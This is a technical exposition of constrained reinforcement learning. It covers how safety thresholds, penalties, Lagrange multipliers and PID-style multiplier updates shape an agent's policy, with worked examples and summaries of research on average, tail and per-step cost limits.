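With K thresholds, some optimal policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic policy would, so the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves the limit on actions for long-run averages, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) extends it to discounted tasks with a countably infinite set of states.

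Moving one of several thresholds can shift more than one probability. Suppose that the careful, ordinary and fast routes use 4, 10 and 6 units of energy, and that the robot may average at most 8. With both limits binding, it mixes all three routes:

| Limit on close passes | Careful | Ordinary | Fast | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 6.75 |
| 12 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 7.2 |

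The robot takes the ordinary route less often when the limit is looser. If the limit on close passes had been the only constraint, the robot would have taken the ordinary route every day at a limit of 10 and on 90 per cent of days at a limit of 12. It would not have taken the careful route at either limit.

### When the agent may not randomise

Some operators won't accept an agent that chooses its actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the examples of a self-driving car and a website that shows customers different pages at random. A carefully controlled random-number generator would make the agent's decisions reproducible, but the operator would still have to explain and take responsibility for them.

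If a robot has three routes and must take the same one every day, its best return jumps from 2 to 8 when the limit d reaches 10, and its cost jumps from 0 to 10. The robot uses none of its allowance when the limit is 9 and about a third of it when the limit is 29.

The same post shows that deciding whether a deterministic agent can meet a given combination of limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical time. The proof uses a road map with N junctions, where the agent scores 1 each time it leaves a chosen junction and two limits together force its discounted total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic agent can reach this total only by visiting every junction exactly once before returning, and deciding whether a map allows such a tour is a classic NP-hard problem. The check is easy with one limit, and if the agent can randomise, the check becomes a linear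 program for any number of limits that share a discount factor.

An agent with a memory can avoid the jumps without randomising. Ross proves that a fixed rotation among policies is optimal when there is one limit on a long-run average. The robot could alternate between careful and ordinary days to average 5, or take the ordinary route on three days out of every five to average 6. For discounted tasks, Feinberg and Shwartz show that some optimal policy randomises only in its early steps, then follows a fixed deterministic rule.

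Agents can also avoid randomising in some tasks with continuous states, because the state itself supplies the randomness. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) covers tasks with bounded rewards and costs in which no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next one. It proves that for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one with the same expected return and costs. If the robot's battery reading each morning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, it can take the ordinary route whenever the reading is below 50 and average a cost of 5. Raising the threshold to 6 moves the cut-off to 60. The averages change smoothly, but on a morning with a reading of 55 the robot now takes the ordinary route instead of the other one. The result doesn't cover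 a robot that always starts from the same dock with a full battery, because that starting state has a positive probability.

### Moving a penalty instead of a threshold

A fixed penalty has the opposite fault. Raising it from 0.11 to 0.59 per unit of cost does not change the three-route robot's policy, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 switches the robot from taking the ordinary route every day, at a cost of 10, to taking the careful route every day, at a cost of 0.

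The designer does at least know the direction of the change. Beutler and Ross prove that cost never rises as the penalty rises. Let π₁ be a best policy at penalty λ₁ and π₂ a best policy at a higher penalty λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own penalty:

R(π₁) − λ₁C(π₁) ≥ R(π₂) − λ₁C(π₂)

R(π₂) − λ₂C(π₂) ≥ R(π₁) − λ₂C(π₁)

Adding these gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₂ costs no more than π₁.

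Penalising only the excess over the threshold avoids the flip. At d = 5, subtracting ρ times the robot's average excess makes 5 the best cost for any ρ above 0.6. Squaring the excess makes the best cost 5 + 0.3/ρ, which is 5.3 for ρ = 1 and 5.03 for ρ = 10. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained training, explains that smooth penalties such as the squared one typically match the constrained problem exactly only as ρ grows without limit. In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, a large ρ can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

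### Changes in the rest of the problem

The best policy also depends on numbers other than the threshold. In *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) examined changes in the discount factor, transition probabilities, per-step costs and task length. They gave conditions under which the best return varies continuously with the discount factor, and showed that the best return and policy for long-run averages are the limits of the discounted ones as that factor approaches 1. Their results on transitions and costs are relevant to agents that must estimate these quantities as they learn. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) examined how optimal randomised policies respond when the cost limits themselves change, and used the results to improve Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm for finding policies that eventually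 stop randomising.

The best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example where an agent starts on the left with probability β and on the right otherwise. On the right, it earns 1 point of reward and 1 point on a safety score. On the left, it can stay, which changes neither score, or move, which earns 1 point of reward but takes 1 off the safety score. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must not fall below zero. When β is above one half, the best policy is to stay on the left with probability (2β − 1)/β. If β rises from 0.6 to 0.8, that probability rises from 33 to 75 per cent, even though the threshold is the same.

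Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound how much a change in the initial distribution can affect the best return, without solving the problem again. They also show how to adapt their bounds to a change in the thresholds. The tightest in their tests was the straight-line bound from the multiplier, which gives only an upper limit. Another bound limits the combined movement of the occupancy measure and the multipliers to a constant times the size of the change. This bound can't hold across a corner, because the multiplier jumps there. For example, λ drops from 0.6 to 0.1 as the robot's threshold crosses 10, however small the step.

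### What carries over to neural networks

Raising the penalty never raises the best policy's cost. The proof compares the best policies in a set and holds for any set, including all neural networks of a given design. The rule that a looser threshold never lowers the best return also applies to these networks. When applied to networks, both results assume that training finds the best one for each penalty or threshold.

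Neural networks trained with a fixed penalty can also switch from one extreme behaviour to another when the penalty changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot on a task called Ant-Circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it kept its cost down but never learned to earn any reward. The experiment tried only penalties of 1, 5 and 50, so some value between 1 and 5 might have produced a compromise.

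The re-weighting theorem is much less useful for neural networks. Many networks give every action at least a small probability, so the theorem's condition on unused actions excludes nothing, and such networks are rarely exactly optimal. The one-state result doesn't carry over because a network uses the same parameters in all states, so training that changes its choice at one junction may also change its behaviour elsewhere.

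Choosing at random between two trained policies before each episode still works when the policies are networks, but this differs from averaging the networks' parameters. Li and colleagues note that a parameter-averaging method is optimal when rewards are quadratic in the parameters. They call this condition highly restrictive, and decision processes don't generally meet it.

Without mixing, the forecasts from the multiplier can fail as well. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a designer chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimise a loss of cos x while keeping sin x at or below a threshold ε. The best choice, x = arcsin ε, moves smoothly with the threshold. At ε = 0.6 the loss is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75, so loosening the threshold to 0.8 should reduce the loss by at most 0.15. The loss falls by 0.2 instead, because the gains from loosening grow as the threshold rises.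 Under a fixed penalty, the best x is π/2 when the penalty is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1, so no penalty selects a value in between. If the designer can randomise between those two extremes, the average loss at ε = 0.6 falls to 0.4, half that of the best single choice, and the forecast from the multiplier becomes exact.

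## Limits on the average, on the worst cases and on every step

The thresholds discussed so far cap the expected total cost of an episode. A designer who sets a limit of 20 might instead want it to apply to the worst episodes, to every episode or to every step. Each choice gives the agent a different problem, and changing the limit affects the best achievable return differently in each.

### What the number can limit

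Let C be the total cost of one episode, which varies from episode to episode. The limit used so far is

E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes. A chance constraint instead caps how often the total exceeds d:

Pr(C > d) ≤ δ

The designer now chooses both the level d and the share δ of episodes that may exceed it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a robot must stay inside a safe region for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This amounts to setting d = 0 and counting each step outside the region as a cost.

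A chance constraint takes no account of how far a bad episode exceeds the level. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does. It is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR(C, α) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes stay at or below. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the ten episodes with the highest costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10 and its CVaR is 100. Some methods, such as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), put the limit on CVaR itself: CVaR(C, α) ≤ d.

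The strictest limit on the total applies to every episode. *Saute RL* (2022) calls it an "almost surely" constraint, meaning that it holds with probability 1:

Pr(C ≤ d) = 1

A designer can also limit the cost c of each step t:

Pr(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t

The limit dₜ may change during the episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a speed limit that changes along a drive.

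### A limit of 20 on the three routes

The three-route robot behaves differently under each kind of limit. Its careful route has return 2 and cost 0, its ordinary route has return 8 and cost 10, and its fast route has return 10 and cost 30. As before, a limit of 20 on the average cost gives an average return of 9, but the robot then takes the fast route, with its cost of 30, on half the days.

If at most 10 per cent of days may have a cost above 20, the robot takes the fast route on 10 per cent of days and earns 8.2. If the worst 10 per cent of days must have an average cost of at most 20, it can take the fast route on only 5 per cent of days. The worst tenth is then half fast days and half ordinary days, and the robot earns 8.1. If no day may have a cost above 20, the robot always takes the ordinary route and earns 8.

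The same calculation at other thresholds gives these returns:

| Threshold d | Average | At most 10% of days above d | Mean of worst 10% | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 2.54 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 9 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8 |
| 29 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 8.19 | 8 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the average limit gives a return that changes smoothly with d. The other limits produce jumps at 10 and 30, even though the robot may randomise. The proof that the frontier is concave relied on mixing two policies to get a cost halfway between theirs, which doesn't work for these limits. If the robot tosses a coin each morning between the careful and fast routes, its average cost is 15, but its worst 10 per cent of days still cost 30. The slope therefore doesn't predict the jumps. Just below d = 30, loosening the CVaR limit adds 0.01 per unit to the return, but the step from 29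 to 30 adds 1.81.

With a chance constraint, the designer can adjust δ instead of d. At a level of 20, the robot's best return is 8 + 2δ, which is linear in δ. Choosing between two policies by coin toss averages their chances of exceeding the level, so the best return is always concave in δ, and a multiplier for δ gives the same kind of forecast as before. The same holds for any limit on the expected value of a function of an episode's total cost. *SteinGate* (2026) uses this general form to target different parts of the cost distribution.

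A chance constraint can be looser than an average limit at the same d. At d = 10 it lets the agent take the fast route on 10 per cent of days, which gives a higher return than the average limit permits but raises the average cost to 12. A CVaR limit at the same d is at least as strict as both. The average cost of the worst tenth of days can't be lower than the average over all days, and it must be above d if more than a tenth of days have costs above d.

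Whether the robot meets a per-step limit also depends on when the close passes happen. Suppose the working day has ten hours and the robot may make at most 2 close passes an hour, which allows up to 20 a day. The ordinary route meets this limit if its ten close passes are spread evenly over the day. If they all happen in the lunch hour, the robot has to take the careful route and earns 2. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on every episode's total is equivalent to a per-step limit that always equals what remains of the episode's allowance.

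### What an average limit leaves open

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how widely damage can vary between episodes under an average limit. Going left earns 1 unit of reward and does 1 unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If no episode may exceed 5 units of damage, the best agent goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay within 5, an agent without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both agents average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but the agent without memory does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes, and 15 or more in about one episode in 15. The average limit allows this variation but doesn't require it, since the agent that always goes left five times also meets it.

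An average can also hide differences between situations. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to collect bonuses among obstacles, with dangerous actions limited to 10 per cent of steps. During training they estimated the expected future cost from each state in a batch. With a standard Lagrangian algorithm, the estimates clustered around the threshold and about half exceeded it.

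They then ran 100 test episodes for each of three standard algorithms on two tasks. Between 47 and 77 episodes in each hundred had more than 10 per cent dangerous actions. Most of these agents also broke the limit on average, which inflates the counts, but the one agent that kept to it, with an average of 9.8 per cent, still exceeded 10 per cent in 47 episodes. The method that Ma and colleagues propose applies the limit separately to each starting state, using a different multiplier for each. It reduced the counts to 3 and 8, but obtained less reward than all three standard algorithms on both tasks.

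Tetteh and Fleming directly measured cost in the worst episodes, using Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with the usual limit of 25. They tested nine combinations of five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks. The mean cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations, the agent's mean cost over all episodes was also above 25, so these ratios partly reflect training that failed to meet the limit.

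The agents whose mean cost was within the limit are clearer evidence. One had a mean of 19 and a CVaR of 139, and another, on a task where the robot pushes a box, had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Because costs are never negative, the mean of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall mean. The second agent was at about that maximum, so nearly all its cost came from a tenth of its episodes. Neither agent performed its task well, though. The first got a reward of 2.9, compared with about 25 for others, and the second got no reward.

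Stricter limits did not always control the worst cases. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger or tail-aware methods in 38 training runs on navigation tasks with many hazards. As the penalties on cost grew, return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. But on tasks where simulated legged robots had to keep below a speed limit, several methods, including an ordinary Lagrangian method trained at a lower threshold, brought the CVaR below 25 and kept a high return.

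They attribute the difference to how often an episode can be both safe and productive. Such episodes were common for the legged robots, but on one navigation task only 7 per cent of episodes were safe. In another test they kept the threshold fixed and added hazards. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the CVaR reached 397. They ran each setting only once, and the result for two hazards didn't fit the trend.

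Even within an episode, the same total can come from scattered lapses or one long violation. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, measured the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode, focusing on the worst cases. On one task, two algorithms were each unsafe in 11 per cent of all training steps, but in the last third of training their longest unsafe runs took up 20 and 50 per cent of the episode. But an agent that cut straight through the forbidden zone scored well on this measure because it crossed quickly, although its final cost was 9 against a limit of 5.

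### Limits on survival

Some harms are poorly described by a running total. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated human bodies to walk within limits on joint torque and on the force of each footfall. Exceeding such a limit means that the gait is getting worse, and a few good steps don't make up for it. They therefore treat each violation as a chance that the episode ends. A step with cost c has a survival probability of exp(−kc), where k sets the severity, and the limit becomes

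E[exp(−kC)] ≥ ρ

where C is the total cost up to a random stopping time and ρ is the required probability of survival. The ending is only a device in the calculation, and the simulated body can keep walking.

This limit penalises rare disasters less than a CVaR limit does. Suppose one robot has a cost of 10 every day, and another has a cost of 0 on 90 per cent of days and 100 on the rest. Both average 10. With k = 0.1 and survival judged at the end of the day, the steady robot survives with probability 0.37 and the erratic one with 0.90. A survival limit therefore favours the erratic robot, even though its CVaR is ten times as high. Once an episode is almost certain to have ended, further cost hardly lowers the chance of survival. Milosevic and colleagues show that survival can stay fixed while expected cost grows without bound.

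If total cost follows an exponential distribution, an average limit of d is the same as a survival limit of 1/(1 + kd). Costs in two legged-robot tasks in Safety-Gymnasium came closest to this distribution. In a driving task where costs did not follow it, agents trained with a fixed k either failed to meet the benchmark's limit of 25 or lost most of their reward.

### Why zero is a special threshold

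*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a limit hard when it equals the lowest cost that any episode can have, which is usually zero, and soft when it is higher. Costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if every cost is zero. A limit of zero therefore has the same effect whether it applies to the average, the worst tenth, every episode or every step, whatever the discount factor or episode length. The exception is a chance constraint with δ above zero, which still allows some episodes to exceed the limit.

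A threshold of zero may also be impossible to meet. Ma and colleagues use the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. If even a few episodes start with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, every policy has a positive expected cost. A network that gives every action some probability also has a positive expected cost wherever a wrong action causes harm.

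Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that designers should nevertheless aim for zero when any violation would be a catastrophe, because no positive number of catastrophes is acceptable. They point out that this makes Lagrangian training difficult, because measured cost can't fall below a threshold of zero. The multiplier can therefore only rise, and results depend heavily on where it starts. If it starts too low, the agent is unsafe, and if it starts too high, the agent stays over-cautious.

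Wagner and colleagues trained ten existing algorithms with a limit of zero, along with their own method. Theirs has no multiplier and requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction. On the four harder tasks, no method completed more than 93 per cent of episodes without a violation, and the agent that reached 93 per cent had a negative return. On one of these tasks, their own method completed 68 per cent of episodes safely and earned more than the agents with better safety records. A designer who sets the threshold at zero still has to decide what actual failure rate is tolerable. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards when such an agent is in use.

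They also loosened the limit for the existing algorithms from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe, roughly in line with the new allowance, and earned little more reward. On the harder ones, they earned modestly more but were clearly less safe. A low shadow price therefore doesn't mean loosening a threshold is harmless, because an agent may use the extra allowance even when it gains very little reward.

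### Discounting, episode length and conversions

Away from zero, the discount factor and the episode length still matter. Ma and colleagues convert a limit r on the share of unsafe steps into a limit on the discounted total over N steps:

d = r(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

This assumes that unsafe steps come at an even rate. With γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, their limit of 10 per cent allows 100 unsafe steps per episode, which becomes a discounted total of 10. The benchmark limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode becomes a discounted total of 2.5. If a designer applied 25 to the discounted total by mistake, the agent could be unsafe for 250 steps per episode.

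Such slips are easy to make. Liu and colleagues use the same symbol for a limit on the discounted total and a limit on the per-step average, although the two differ by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ also makes a fixed limit on the discounted total stricter. A limit of 10 allows 10 per cent of steps to be unsafe at γ = 0.99, but only 1.6 per cent at γ = 0.999.

An agent can meet a discounted limit by delaying harm. With γ = 0.99, 25 unsafe steps at the start of a 1,000-step episode add about 22 to the discounted total, while 25 at the end add about 0.001. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the fact that discounting is equivalent to giving the episode a random length. At γ = 0.99 each step has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so the limit effectively covers about 100 steps, however long the agent runs.

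Short episodes can make an agent look safer under a limit on undiscounted total cost. Eckel and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot in a task where episodes can end early. Early in training, one algorithm had a lower cost per episode than another, but its episodes were much shorter, and its longest unsafe stretches took up a larger share of each episode.

Length matters even more when the limit is on the chance of any violation. If each step independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one violation is about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000.

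A designer who has only an average-cost algorithm can still guarantee a limit on the tail, but the agent may have to be more cautious than that limit requires. The chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping that number at 0.01 keeps the chance at or below 1 per cent. If unsafe steps come in bursts of 50, however, the same cap allows a burst in only one episode in 5,000. Similarly, an average limit of αd guarantees that CVaR is at most d, because the worst share α of episodes can't account for more than the total cost. For the three-route robot, a CVaR limit of 20 on the worst tenth of days would become an average limit of 2. Its return would then be 3.2, compared with 8.1 under the CVaR limit itself.

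## How training turns a threshold into behaviour

A safety threshold influences an agent indirectly, through the training algorithm. The way the algorithm works affects how closely the trained agent keeps to the threshold. Some newer algorithms train one agent for a range of thresholds, so an operator can change the threshold without retraining the agent.

### The multiplier update

Most methods put a price λ on each unit of cost and change it as training proceeds. After round k, the algorithm sets

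λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + K(Cₖ − d))

where Cₖ is the cost it measured in that round, d is the threshold and K is the step size.

Take the three-route robot again (careful: return 2, cost 0; ordinary: return 8, cost 10; fast: return 10, cost 30). Let d be 5 and K be 0.025, start λ at 0, and suppose that the robot always takes the best route at the current price. The first three updates are:

1. At λ = 0 the robot takes the fast route. Its cost of 30 is 25 above the threshold, so λ rises by 0.025 × 25 to 0.625.
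2. At λ = 0.625 the careful route scores 2 and the ordinary route 1.75, so the robot takes the careful route. Its cost is 5 below the threshold, and λ falls to 0.5.
3. At λ = 0.5 the ordinary route scores 3, so the robot takes that. Its cost is 5 above the threshold, and λ rises to 0.625 again.

From then on λ alternates between 0.625 and 0.5. Over many rounds the robot averages a cost of 5 and a return of 5, the best possible at this threshold. But the designer will normally deploy a single policy, and the one in place when training stops has a cost of either 0 or 10.

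With a smaller step size of K = 0.0025, λ ends up within 0.0125 of 0.6, the value at which the careful and ordinary routes are equally good, but the robot still switches between them. λ also takes about 40 rounds to get there, and the robot exceeds the threshold in all of them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that convergence proofs for such methods have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. An agent may therefore go through many unsafe policies before λ takes full effect.

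### Why the cost oscillates

A neural network's behaviour usually changes gradually, but its cost still tends to swing above and below the threshold. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks. They attribute this to λ being a running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps growing while the cost is above the threshold, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the threshold, and the agent goes on becoming more cautious. By the time λ has fallen far enough, the cost is rising again.

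The table illustrates this with invented costs, a threshold of 25 and a step size of 0.01. The last column adds a correction explained below. Both columns use the same costs for comparison, although in a real run the costs would depend on λ.

| Round | Measured cost | Excess | λ from the running sum | λ with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
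| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

When only the running sum is used, the penalty per unit of cost is higher in round 4 than in round 1, even though the agent's cost has fallen from 65 to 15.

Stooke and colleagues add two terms, which turn the rule into a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × S + K_D × D)

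Here Δ is the current excess, S is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and D is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term, K_P × Δ, responds immediately to the current excess. With K_P at 0.01, as in the table, λ has already fallen from 0.80 to 0.60 when the cost reaches the threshold. The derivative term, K_D × D, raises λ whenever the cost is rising, even below the threshold. In round 5 the cost rises from 15 to 20, so a K_D of 0.01 would add 0.05 to λ.

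The damping also follows from a short calculation. Suppose the policy has a single parameter x, f(x) is the loss (minus the return), g(x) is the excess cost, and x and λ change continuously during training:

ẋ = −f′ − λg′ and λ̇ = αg + βġ

Dots are rates of change over training and dashes are slopes in x. The ordinary update has β = 0, and the proportional term makes β positive. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

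ẍ + (f″ + λg″ + βg′²)ẋ + αg g′ = 0

This equation has the same form as that of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term pulls the excess back towards zero, and the bracket acts as friction. With β = 0, the friction depends entirely on the curvature of the loss and the cost, so it may be small or even negative. The proportional term adds βg′², which is never negative, to the friction and leaves the resting point at zero excess.

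On a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach buttons, the ordinary update of λ made costs oscillate at thresholds of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term to the update damped these oscillations. A larger step size for λ also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes from one round to the next, and the agent received less reward. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total constraint violation during training over a wide range of step sizes.

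Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, object that PID control is itself very sensitive to its settings, which rarely transfer well from one task to another. Their method, which includes PID control as a special case, borrows active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering. It estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than λ, such as noise or changes in the policy, and corrects λ for that drift. They report reductions of up to 74 per cent in the rate of violations and up to 67 per cent in the average cost, though typical reductions are presumably smaller. They also derive a minimum setting for the drift estimator that guarantees stability, but it depends on how strongly the drift varies with the cost, which a designer would have to estimate.

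### Whether the final multiplier is a shadow price

If training solved the constrained problem exactly, the final λ would equal the shadow price, except at kinks of the frontier. Stooke and colleagues use λ to control cost and don't test how well it estimates the shadow price, but their work gives several reasons to be cautious about using it that way.

One is incomplete convergence. Each round improves the policy only part of the way, so λ may drift from the right value even if it starts there. In the robot example above, λ ends at 0.625 or 0.5, which average 0.5625, about 6 per cent below the true shadow price of 0.6. With PID control, a single reading of λ also includes temporary terms. If K_P is 0.01 and the last measured cost is 5 above the threshold, λ is 0.05 too high. The running-sum part of λ, averaged over the last stretch of training, is therefore a better estimate of the shadow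 price than the final value of λ.

λ also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct λ ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues trained a simple robot with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. With the largest rewards, λ had not reached its full value by the end of training, so using it then to estimate the shadow price would have given too low a figure.

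Their remedy for this sensitivity makes λ harder to interpret. They multiply the cost part of each policy update by a factor b, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. (A gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises a quantity fastest, and its length is the rate of increase.) When the threshold is binding, the two gradients point the same way at the best policy, and the ratio of their lengths is the shadow price. The scaled λ therefore settles near 1 in every task, and a designer has to multiply it by b to recover the shadow price.

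Errors in the measured cost do more damage than errors in the measured return. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why for agents that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour. Adding a constant to every estimated return doesn't change which policy looks best. But the algorithm compares the estimated cost with a fixed threshold, so adding a constant to the cost has the same effect as moving the threshold. Suppose the three-route robot has a threshold of 8 and its estimated cost is always 5 too low. The true cost then settles at 13 while the designer sees 8, and λ settles at 0.1 instead of the correct 0.6.

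Different seeds can also lead to different policies at the same threshold. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PID control to push a box with a robot. Some seeds ended with a return of about 15 and others with about 5, although each learning curve looked stable. The multiplier from a run that ended at 5 can at best describe the effect of small changes to that poor policy, so it can't show that another seed would have gained 10 more points.

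A designer can check λ by training again at a nearby threshold, but variation between seeds limits this check too. If returns have a standard deviation of 1 between seeds, and the designer trains five agents at each of two thresholds 5 units apart, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.13 per unit. A true shadow price of 0.1 would then be indistinguishable from zero. A converged multiplier can probably distinguish a slack threshold from one that substantially reduces return, but the designer needs a second set of training runs to confirm a forecast of the return at another threshold.

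### Thresholds that change during training

The designer can also move the threshold while the agent is learning. Sootla and colleagues start with a strict one and loosen it gradually, a method they call Simmer. They had noticed that agents cause a burst of harm early in training, and that the burst is smaller when the threshold is low. In their main experiments the threshold began at 10 and rose to 25 in steps of 5, with 200 epochs (rounds of data collection and learning) between changes. The agent also received its remaining budget as an input. They compared it with an ordinary PID agent whose threshold was 25 throughout:

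| Task | Final return, schedule | Final return, fixed at 25 | Cost per 100 training steps, schedule | Cost per 100 training steps, fixed at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goal | 25.2 | 26.2 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.4 | 10.5 | 1.83 | 2.56 |
| Point robot, push box | 10.3 | 10.5 | 1.77 | 2.28 |
| Car robot, reach goal | 24.0 | 27.5 | 1.78 | 2.55 |
| Car robot, press buttons | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.81 | 2.55 |
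| Car robot, push box | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.44 | 2.01 |

The schedule reduced the cost incurred during training by 22 to 30 per cent. Most of this reduction came from its lower average threshold, because both agents stayed close to whatever threshold applied at the time. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a fixed threshold of 25 allows 2.5 units of cost per 100 steps, while the average of the schedule's thresholds (10, 15, 20 and 25) allows 1.75, which is 30 per cent less.

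By the end of training, both agents had a cost near 25 on five of the six tasks and below it on the sixth. Their returns were also similar, apart from a drop of 3.5 for the car robot on the goal task, so the strict start doesn't seem to have made the agents permanently overcautious. But it didn't clearly improve them either, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that learning a series of policies takes more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the schedule's effect, because the scheduled agent also had the extra input and, on some tasks, different controller settings.

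They also tried schedules that react to the agent. One version raises the threshold when the measured cost is well below a planned value and lowers it when the cost is above that value. On a pendulum swing-up task where no episode may exceed the limit, this schedule reduced the number of episodes that did. When the limit applied to the average cost, simple tasks didn't need a reactive schedule, because agents that received the remaining budget as an input already followed the threshold well.

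Zhang and colleagues move the limit in the opposite direction. Their target starts at the untrained agent's own cost and falls smoothly to the threshold:

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

This formula applies to an agent whose cost is steady at C₀ when training begins, and c sets how fast the target falls. With C₀ = 65 and d = 25, the target is about 54 when ct = 1, 33 when ct = 3 and 27 when ct = 5. The stated reason for lowering the target gradually is that a large initial excess makes λ jump, which leads to overshoot and repeated violations later. A strict start seems better when training can hurt someone, as with a physical robot. In a simulator, only the finished agent matters, and a smooth descent may make it easier to train.

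Liu and colleagues warn that changing the threshold during training can make the multiplier unstable. But they produced their training data by gradually raising the threshold of a PID agent, and changing the threshold in steps of 5 caused no obvious problems in Simmer. The risk of instability probably depends on how large and frequent the changes are.

### Recomputing the remaining budget

An agent that receives its remaining budget as an input can adjust its behaviour within an episode. If z is the remaining budget and c the cost of the latest step, the simplest rule is

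z ← z − c, starting from z = d

When the limit is on discounted costs, Sootla and colleagues update the remaining allowance z with the rule z ← (z − c)/γ. If z is 8, γ is 0.99 and the agent incurs a cost of 1, then z becomes 7/0.99, or about 7.07. They divide by γ because later costs count for less, so the same discounted allowance covers slightly more of them.

They give the example of a robot that can reach its goal by two paths through a hazardous area, each of which stays within the limit. The paths cross, and a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing exceeds the limit. Its position alone doesn't show how much of the budget it has already used.

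In a standard CMDP with a limit on average cost, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and, in an episode of fixed length, the time left. Sootla and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the best policy must depend on the remaining budget even under such a limit. Giving the agent the remaining budget as an input can still make learning easier, because the agent then receives information about its costs at every step instead of only at the end. On the pendulum task, a Lagrangian agent with this input kept its average cost within the limit almost throughout training, while the same algorithm without it had trouble converging. Sootla and colleagues used the same settings for both, and tuning might have helped the second one.

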